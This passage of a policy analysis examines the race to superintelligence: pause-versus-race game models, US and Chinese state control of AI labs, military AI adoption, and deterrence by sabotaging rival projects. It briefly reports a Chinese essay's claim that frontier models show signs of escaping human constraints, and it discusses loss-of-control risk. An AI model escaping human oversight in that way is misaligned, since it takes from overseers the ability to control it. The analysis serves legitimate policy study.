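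This model may understate the case for restraint because it assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country facing an accelerating rival gains no safety by holding back. If the second country's acceleration added another K of danger, then whenever K exceeded the original threshold, each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, and the two would not need to trust each other. How much danger a second racer adds is therefore among the most important things to find out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a separate game to risks that accumulate over time and also finds that such risks could make cooperation possible.

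### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel and colleagues allow the two states to be unequal and calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before each would rather pause. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
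- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 1 − W and a catastrophe −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe if it wins. A state that races raises its score by 0.15 but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula, with σ equal to 1/m. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model one of the two states always builds it, so σ measures luck instead.

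Consider two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

Let C be the severity of a catastrophe. When C is about 1.59, a state's expected payoff from breaking a joint pause is 0.5, the same as from keeping it. If C is higher, neither state gains by breaking the pause. If C were above 8.86, a state would pause even against a racing rival, because it would still have an 18% chance of winning and so of preventing a catastrophe.

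Between these two values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. When one state is ahead, there is a fourth possibility, in which the frontrunner pauses and only the laggard races. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges of C for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Frontrunner's lead (Δ) | Both race | Trust needed | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
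|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

A small lead makes a joint pause harder to sustain, because the laggard expects to lose if both pause and can overtake the frontrunner by racing. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner still wins 62% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. The frontrunner can therefore risk being careful, and the laggard may take advantage of its caution.

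With these settings, only the laggard may race once the lead exceeds about 0.134, or roughly nine tenths of the gain from racing. If leads in time work the same way, a six-month US lead would be large enough for this outcome as long as skipping precautions saved China less than about seven months. Nobody has measured how much time skipping precautions would save.

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. When the states are level, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold for a stable joint pause from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling σ to 0.2 reduces the threshold to 0.76, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

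### What if the 15% is wrong?

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of respondents in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. Respondents in an older survey gave a combined 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But these estimates are about the effects of advanced AI in general, not the added danger of racing compared with a perfectly safe alternative.

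Changing the 15% also changes the speed that a state gains by racing, because the model treats danger and speed as two sides of the same choice. A state that accepts twice the risk gets twice the boost. The 15% could also be wrong in another way, if the same shortcuts are simply more or less dangerous than Roussel and colleagues think. The boost should then stay at 0.15. For level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are:

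| Risk from racing | Joint pause stable, boost changes | Pause against any rival, boost changes | Joint pause stable, boost fixed | Pause against any rival, boost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 | 6.77 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.3 | 0.29 | 3.06 |

The case for a joint pause is fairly robust if a catastrophe would be very bad. If the boost is fixed, a government that puts C at 10 would break a joint pause only if the risk from racing were below about 3.5%. The case for pausing alone is much less robust. If the boost changes, a higher risk even weakens that case, because a reckless rival becomes harder to beat.

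The model may also overstate the benefits of pausing. A joint pause in the model always ends with one state safely building superintelligence, so the result supports careful development more directly than it supports a permanent ban. If a pause left a 5% risk of catastrophe, and racing gained correspondingly less speed, the threshold for a stable joint pause would rise from 1.59 to about 2.0. The increase is modest, but a real pause could fail in other ways, for example if alignment research made no progress without newer models to study.

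A government may not know which of these cases it is in. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing for all of them by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is not meant to win the race or limit its pace. If it worked, it would reduce the winner's advantage and so make a joint pause easier to sustain.

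### What leaders and the public believe

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office in January 2025, when he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, so concern among officials can also fall.

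The American public is worried about AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, found that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. These polls mostly measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, or what policy they want. Roussel and colleagues say a different variable is rising, which is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning.

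Among lab leaders, Amodei and Musk have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula by which someone who believes this should prefer joint restraint to winning alone if catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as victory is good. Altman and Hassabis have both said that the risk is not zero, and Hassabis has added that it is probably not negligible.

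Trump's position has changed. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes his earlier declaration that "America is going to win it". On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published the same day, said that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with Xi. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI in general. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

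Someone who will accept guardrails if the country can keep its lead has a conditional preference, as in a trust dilemma. But guardrails are a much smaller concession than a pause, and Trump's remarks have changed too often to show a settled view of the danger.

Chinese leader Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

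The essay is evidence that Chinese leaders have heard of the danger, and an American government should raise its estimate of the chance that China would hold back, at least slightly. However, the essay doesn't commit China to a policy, and the Chinese government could have reasons to encourage American caution whatever it plans to do itself. Leaders who take an intelligence explosion seriously also have a new reason to fear coming second.

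## How governments take control of labs and put AI to military use

A government that wants to win or stop a race to superintelligence needs some control over the labs that would build it. The US government has little formal control over AI research, but during 2026 it tried several ways to get more.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four possible scenarios. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. Under "Light-Touch", companies stay in charge of AI development and the government does little more than help with security. Under a "US National Project", the government takes control of domestic development and races for a decisive advantage over other states. In the other two scenarios, states restrain each other, by threatening sabotage in one and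 by agreeing to a halt in the other.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control as high under both Light-Touch and a National Project. They expect a National Project to lower the risk of misuse, for example by terrorists, from high to low, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. But they expect it to raise the risks of war and of a lasting tyranny from medium to high. These ratings are their own judgements, and they reject both options.

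A government can also stop at several points between the two. The likely effects of each form of control are:

| Form of control | Number of racers | Secrecy | Security of model weights | Effect on a foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Unchanged | Little change | Left to each lab | Little change |
| Procurement | Unchanged, but contracts strengthen some labs | Higher for military versions | Better on classified systems | More reason to adopt military AI |
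| Licensing | May fall if small developers can't afford to comply | The government learns more, the public may not | Can be a condition of the licence | Less to fear, but an easier lead to close |
| Embedded evaluators | Unchanged | Labs can hide less from the government | Problems come to light sooner, but more people have access | Reassuring only if the rival can see the results |
| National project | One at home | Very high | Strongest defences, but also the strongest attacks | Strong reason to race, steal or sabotage |

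### Promises with deadlines

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies made a voluntary commitment to controls and audits. The Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on AI in general, now oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

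On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but faces no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

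Deadlines make it easier to see who has broken a promise, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Auditors may hesitate to give bad news to a company that chooses and pays them. The trade commission's role could matter more in the long run, because it could tell labs which joint safety measures are legal. It enforces antitrust law, which labs might violate by privately agreeing to slow down.

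### The Pentagon as a customer

Armed forces can influence a lab without new powers by attaching conditions to contracts. Anthropic let national security agencies use its model Claude but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

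The department had issued two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

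Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

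The government's best argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. A company that can change a model's behaviour could, in principle, make it fail during a war. But the designation went well beyond cancelling a contract, since it also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. If the designation stands, a lab that refuses a military use could lose business to rivals that accept it, and then lose some of its other customers.

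Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has made it riskier for a lab to refuse a use it considers unsafe, and every other lab that sells to the Pentagon has seen this. Anthropic is still in the race and can train stronger models as fast as it likes.

### Asking labs to stop

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to a summary of the report on the news site Digg, the agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. Both labs had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government first. In a joint statement on 5 December, the labs did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding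 safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

If the report is right, the government is willing to ask labs to stop a dangerous line of research without waiting for a law. Asking them to stop automating AI research would be much harder, because it would threaten their main business and the danger is harder to demonstrate. Cryptography is a small part of what the labs do, and officials can easily see the danger of broken encryption.

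Such a request also doesn't cover foreign labs. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her objection is strongest when others can find the same weakness with slightly older models, and weaker when only the leading labs have enough compute to do the research.

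### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main power | Limits on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
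| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside labs | Binding safety standards and liability | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A law would at least make the criteria public and harder to change for a favoured company. But requiring approval before release doesn't prevent a lab from using a dangerous model internally.

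The SAFE AI Act would help close that gap. Its evaluators would test models before a lab deployed them internally and before it released them. CAISI, the government's AI test centre, could require labs to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would make labs pay for some of the harm that now falls on others, although no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

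The bill's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In Gan's baseline, that is as long as the whole takeoff period.

Schiff argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that the law should require independent monitors for every AI company. Under such a law, unlike a voluntary promise, a careful lab would not have to fear that a domestic rival will skip the same step, though foreign rivals could still skip it.

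The three proposals have little bipartisan support. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, a Democrat, as saying that "No industry gets to police itself", which is nearly the opposite of Trump's position. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the proposals. The FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, when it first appeared in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that this version was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

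### One national project?

The government could go further by nationalising the labs, starting its own project or partnering with companies. Barnett and Scher say one possible legal route for bringing in private labs is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make firms put government orders first.

The state would mainly contribute authority, secrecy and a way to combine the labs' compute, rather than money. Barnett and Scher put spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. That share would be somewhat over $150 billion a year today, and private investors already put more than that into US AI.

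Combined compute is also the best reason to expect a merged project to be faster. If five companies held equal shares of US compute, a merged project would have five times as much as any one of them, equivalent to about 14 months of growth at Gan's rate. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a faster project could even reduce racing with China, because a larger lead leaves more time to slow down later.

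But merging the labs might not produce a larger lead. Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own labs. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment.

A merger would end most of the racing between US labs, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would do much less for safety if it turned a commercial contest into a national one, because the stakes would be higher. In Gan's model, a racer waits another month only if the delay removes enough danger. For three labs competing for half of the industry's value, the required reduction is about 8.3%. For two racers with the same prize, it is about 4.3%, so they go more slowly. If the two racers are states and each believes the winner takes everything,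 the required reduction rises to 8.0%, and they race almost as hard as the three labs did.

The effect of a merger on security is also uncertain. If spies have an independent 10% chance each year of stealing the weights of each of five labs, they have a 41% chance of stealing at least one set. A single project with the same 10% risk would be safer, unless its importance attracted attacks that made theft more than four times as likely. Forethought expects a single project's weights to be harder to steal but also a more tempting target, and doesn't know which effect would be larger. The government could get part of the security benefit without a merger by requiring strong security from every lab.

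Forethought worries most that centralising AI development would concentrate power. When several labs exist, each lab's rivals have the expertise and motive to expose its abuses, and competition pushes each lab to sell access to its best systems. A single project could keep those systems for itself and the officials who run it. The project could have checks and balances, but officials could abandon such policies more easily than a company can escape its competitors. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, although it is very uncertain.

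Part of its argument is that governments could regulate the worst effects of racing between separate labs. Two years later, Congress has not done so. That inaction makes keeping labs separate look worse than it did in 2024, but it doesn't reduce the risks of concentrated power.

Barnett and Scher think the US government is likely to pursue a national AI project but unlikely to succeed. To succeed, the government would have to stay ahead of China, prevent theft and war, align its AI, use that AI to gain a decisive advantage, and keep insiders from seizing power. They add that the government could halt domestic AI development more easily if it changed its mind, because it would have only one project to stop.

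Recent calls for public ownership mostly have other motives. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that oligarchs shouldn't control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to consider taking over OpenAI and Anthropic if markets judge them financially unviable, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Adam Thierer replies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution has prompted similar calls for political control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticises Republicans who support federal stakes in private companies. Such stakes could make the race worse, because the government would profit from a lab's growth.

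### Beijing's hold over Chinese labs

The Chinese government has more ways to direct its labs. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A 2017 law requires every organisation to help with state intelligence work. State-backed investors hold 1% stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, which can give the state far more influence than a 1% shareholder would normally have. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

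So far, China's powers over its AI labs amount to a licensing system with strong informal pressure rather than a national project. Several Chinese labs still compete, and many publish their models' weights, which a state running a secret crash programme would be unlikely to allow. The 2023 rules mostly concern content, and they exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, a gap that most American rules share.

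The clearest difference is that American labs can refuse their government more than Chinese labs can. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court and win at least one ruling. A Chinese lab could not expect that protection, because the Communist Party controls the courts. Beijing could therefore probably merge its labs faster than Washington could, which might cancel much of what the United States gained from merging its own. Beijing could also slow down its labs more quickly if it wanted to.

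### Military use is a different contest

Labs race to build stronger models, while armed forces mostly compete to make good use of existing ones. A country can therefore lead in military use even if its labs are behind. If frontier training halted, the military competition would continue, probably for years, because armed forces are still learning what current systems can do. The typical dangers also differ. A faulty targeting system can kill the wrong people or start a fight that nobody ordered, even if it has no goals of its own.

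Pressure for speed can take decisions away from people without anyone intending it. Suppose ten officers, each working ten hours a day, check the targets that an AI system proposes. They have 12 minutes for each target if the system proposes 500 a day, but only 36 seconds if it proposes 10,000. A person still approves every strike but has too little time to judge it. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that officers had typically spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender. Israel's armed forces said their analysts had to examine each target independently.

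Pentagon policy now creates pressure to field AI before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo calls for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. For comparison, METR's staff needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to assess how fast the company's research was accelerating. Thirty days may be enough to prepare a model that drafts reports, but it is very little time to find rare failures in one that helps to direct a battle. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half in May 2025, to 46 people. These decisions are good evidence of haste, but they don't show that haste has caused an accident.

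However, armed forces have a strong reason to avoid unreliable weapons. A system that mistakes friends for enemies kills its own side's soldiers, so the force that uses it suffers much of the harm. A lab in Gan's three-way race, by contrast, takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. Commanders therefore have good reason to demand proof that a weapon works before they depend on it in battle. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required realistic testing and a review by senior officials.

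This argument works best for failures that are frequent enough to appear in exercises. Rare failures, and those an enemy provokes, may appear only in combat. Commanders also have less reason to worry about harm to foreign civilians, or about a false alarm that pushes two nuclear powers towards war. And armed forces will sometimes accept unreliable weapons if they are cheap, such as a drone that misses half the time but costs a tenth as much as a missile that always hits.

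Military demand can also speed up the race between labs, because a military that wants the newest model within a month favors the lab that releases first. Insisting on "any lawful use" favors the lab that sets the fewest conditions on how its models are used.

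## Sabotage as a threat against a rival's AI project

A government can regulate its own labs or take them over, but it has no authority over a rival's. If it fears that a foreign project will give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, it can seek an agreement or threaten to damage the project.

### Why a state might strike before it is overtaken

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two rational states should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why such states sometimes fight anyway. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies two of his answers to superintelligence. First, states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, so each misjudges what deal the other would accept. Second, nobody can make a state keep a promise once it has become strong enough to break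 it (the commitment problem).

Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 in later years. A war now would give everything to the winner and cost each side 10, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. An even split would give each 50, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose B will have superintelligence next year, which would cut A's chance of winning a war to 5%. Fighting next year would be worth 0.05 × 90 − 10 = −5.5 to A, so A wouldn't fight, and B wouldn't need to give it anything. B can hand over all of this year's 10, but A has no reason to believe a promise to share the other 90. A therefore expects 40 from attacking now and at most 10 from waiting, so it attacks, although both sides would have been better off with the even split.

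Powell (2006) traces both preventive war and pre-emptive attack to large, rapid shifts of power. A small shift is easier to manage. If A's chance of winning would fall only to 45%, waiting would be worth 10 + (0.45 × 90 − 10) = 40.5 to A, and B could keep the peace by giving up this year's share.

How much each side would lose in a war matters just as much. If each lost 45, as nuclear powers easily could, A would end up with only 5 by attacking now, less than B can offer. But A might lose much less by trying sabotage. Suppose it would lose 5, and success would keep the two states equal and preserve the even split. A would then do better to try sabotage than to accept B's offer if sabotage had more than a 30% chance of working and didn't start a war.

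### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned this reasoning into a proposal for keeping the peace, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid. Rivals have a reason to act because the state could use superintelligence to dominate them, or could lose control of it, which could destroy them.

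States' possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

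Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They also say that security at most labs is lax, that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it.

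*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, makes the weaker claim that MAIM can be expected to become the default as nations wake up to the possibility. This fits the evidence better. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody was seeing threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. Successful covert sabotage would stay secret, so the lack of reports proves little. But neither government has made such a threat or seems to expect one, so the threat isn't deterring anyone yet.

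### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, each superpower protected enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking first. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, objects that MAIM reverses this logic because it relies on a standing threat to strike first.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of AI sabotage |
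|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the forbidden act | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Data centres are visible, but most of what happens inside them isn't |
| A clear line | Any use of nuclear weapons | Fully automated AI research, which arrives by degrees |
| Ability to stop the act | Not needed, since the threat is to punish it | Essential, but sabotage may only cause a delay |
| Time to respond | Protected forces can wait until after the attack | The response must come before the rival succeeds |
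| Certainty of retaliation | High, because enough weapons would survive | Lower, because a leader must attack first on uncertain evidence |
| Limits on escalation | Both sides fear the first use of a nuclear weapon | There are many lower steps, but no agreed place to stop |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raised several of these differences, including the difficulty of identifying an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are applying the wrong test, because MAIM is a threat to disrupt a project, much like US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and doesn't depend on retaliation. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

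That reply addresses attribution but not Mazarr's objection. If sabotage is easier before a project has strengthened its defences, each side has an incentive to act early. Nuclear deterrence was stable largely because neither side had that incentive.

### Knowing when a rival has crossed the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without people, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. MIRI's main criticism is that a foreign government couldn't tell when a project had crossed this line. Research becomes automated gradually, and a developer could keep taking small steps that never quite justify an attack. A model built to write better software will also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Its abilities can also grow after training, in ways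 the developer didn't foresee.

Recent measurements support this criticism. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its permission, could only estimate the speed-up there within a wide range, and foreign spies would probably know less. OpenAI's agents became much better at research tasks between March and October 2026, but it would be hard to say which month a rival should have acted in.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. To address this, they propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspections to detect. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which states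 have good reason to resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter rivals. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. States could also clarify their limits through talks or through mild sabotage that serves as a warning.

The comparison with the power grid supports only half of their case. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so only the response is uncertain. With AI, a government may not know whether its rival has crossed the line at all, so it could attack a project that was well short of the line or miss one that had crossed it.

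### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. If a model is damaged, its developer can restart from an earlier version. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept progressing, only more slowly. The sample of games is small, though, and the players and facilitators had to guess how well sabotage would work.

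Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal soon after its publication in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's summary, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a very successful attack might not change who is ahead. If the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, an attack that destroyed 80% of the US compute would still leave the United States with 1.8 times China's total. If compute doubles every six months, the loss would equal about 14 months of growth. The delay would be longer if the attack also cut off the supply of new chips.

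Rehman and colleagues add that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so a government that risks only its project may as well try. For example, if superintelligence is worth 100 to the government and the project has a 20% chance of surviving sabotage, the government can expect to gain by going ahead as long as the project costs less than 20. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which makes escalation more dangerous.

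Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful without stopping every project. A state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. If rivals reserved their harshest threats for the most dangerous methods, the state would also have a reason to choose safer ones. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

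Slower progress isn't automatically safer. If sabotage delayed a US lab by six months when it had a seven-month lead over China, the lab would have one month left to spend on safety before China caught up. Sabotage is more likely to help alignment if both sides slow down afterwards. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might agree to this, since a government frightened enough to attack a US project would probably also accept limits on its own projects.

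### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM would hold back a US project, which is the product of three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay US development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

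The same numbers imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, made up of the 25% in which the United States backs down and another 17% in which it doesn't. So even if Delaney is right about how the two governments would behave, serious sabotage would lead to a confrontation instead of a joint slowdown about two times in five.

There are good reasons to doubt the first two steps. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that the leader in AI couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A disarming first strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and no state could test the whole operation in advance. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons already make it quite secure against invasion. If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon, they have much less reason to attack a US project.

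Karl Mueller writes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Fear of being disarmed could therefore lead to an attack even if a disarming strike is impossible. But he also suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and might then steal or copy what it could and try to put the technology to better use. In that case, spying on US labs would serve China better than sabotaging them.

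The threat of equal retaliation may not deter a state from attacking. Mueller points out that a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a stronger one. The leader would then have to threaten something its rival valued more, and the rival might not believe the threat. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls that Henry Kissinger identified this problem in 1957. American threats to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying them out would have been so disastrous. The United States later adopted more limited options, and MAIM's ladder serves a similar purpose, although its lower steps are less likely to work even though they are easier to believe.

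Rehman and colleagues feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so a rival that waited for better evidence might wait too long. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack with or without their proposal. They see clear warnings and inspections as ways to make the situation less chaotic. They are right that rejecting MAIM wouldn't remove the temptation, but their argument doesn't rule out the possibility that publicly endorsing sabotage would make governments more willing to use it.

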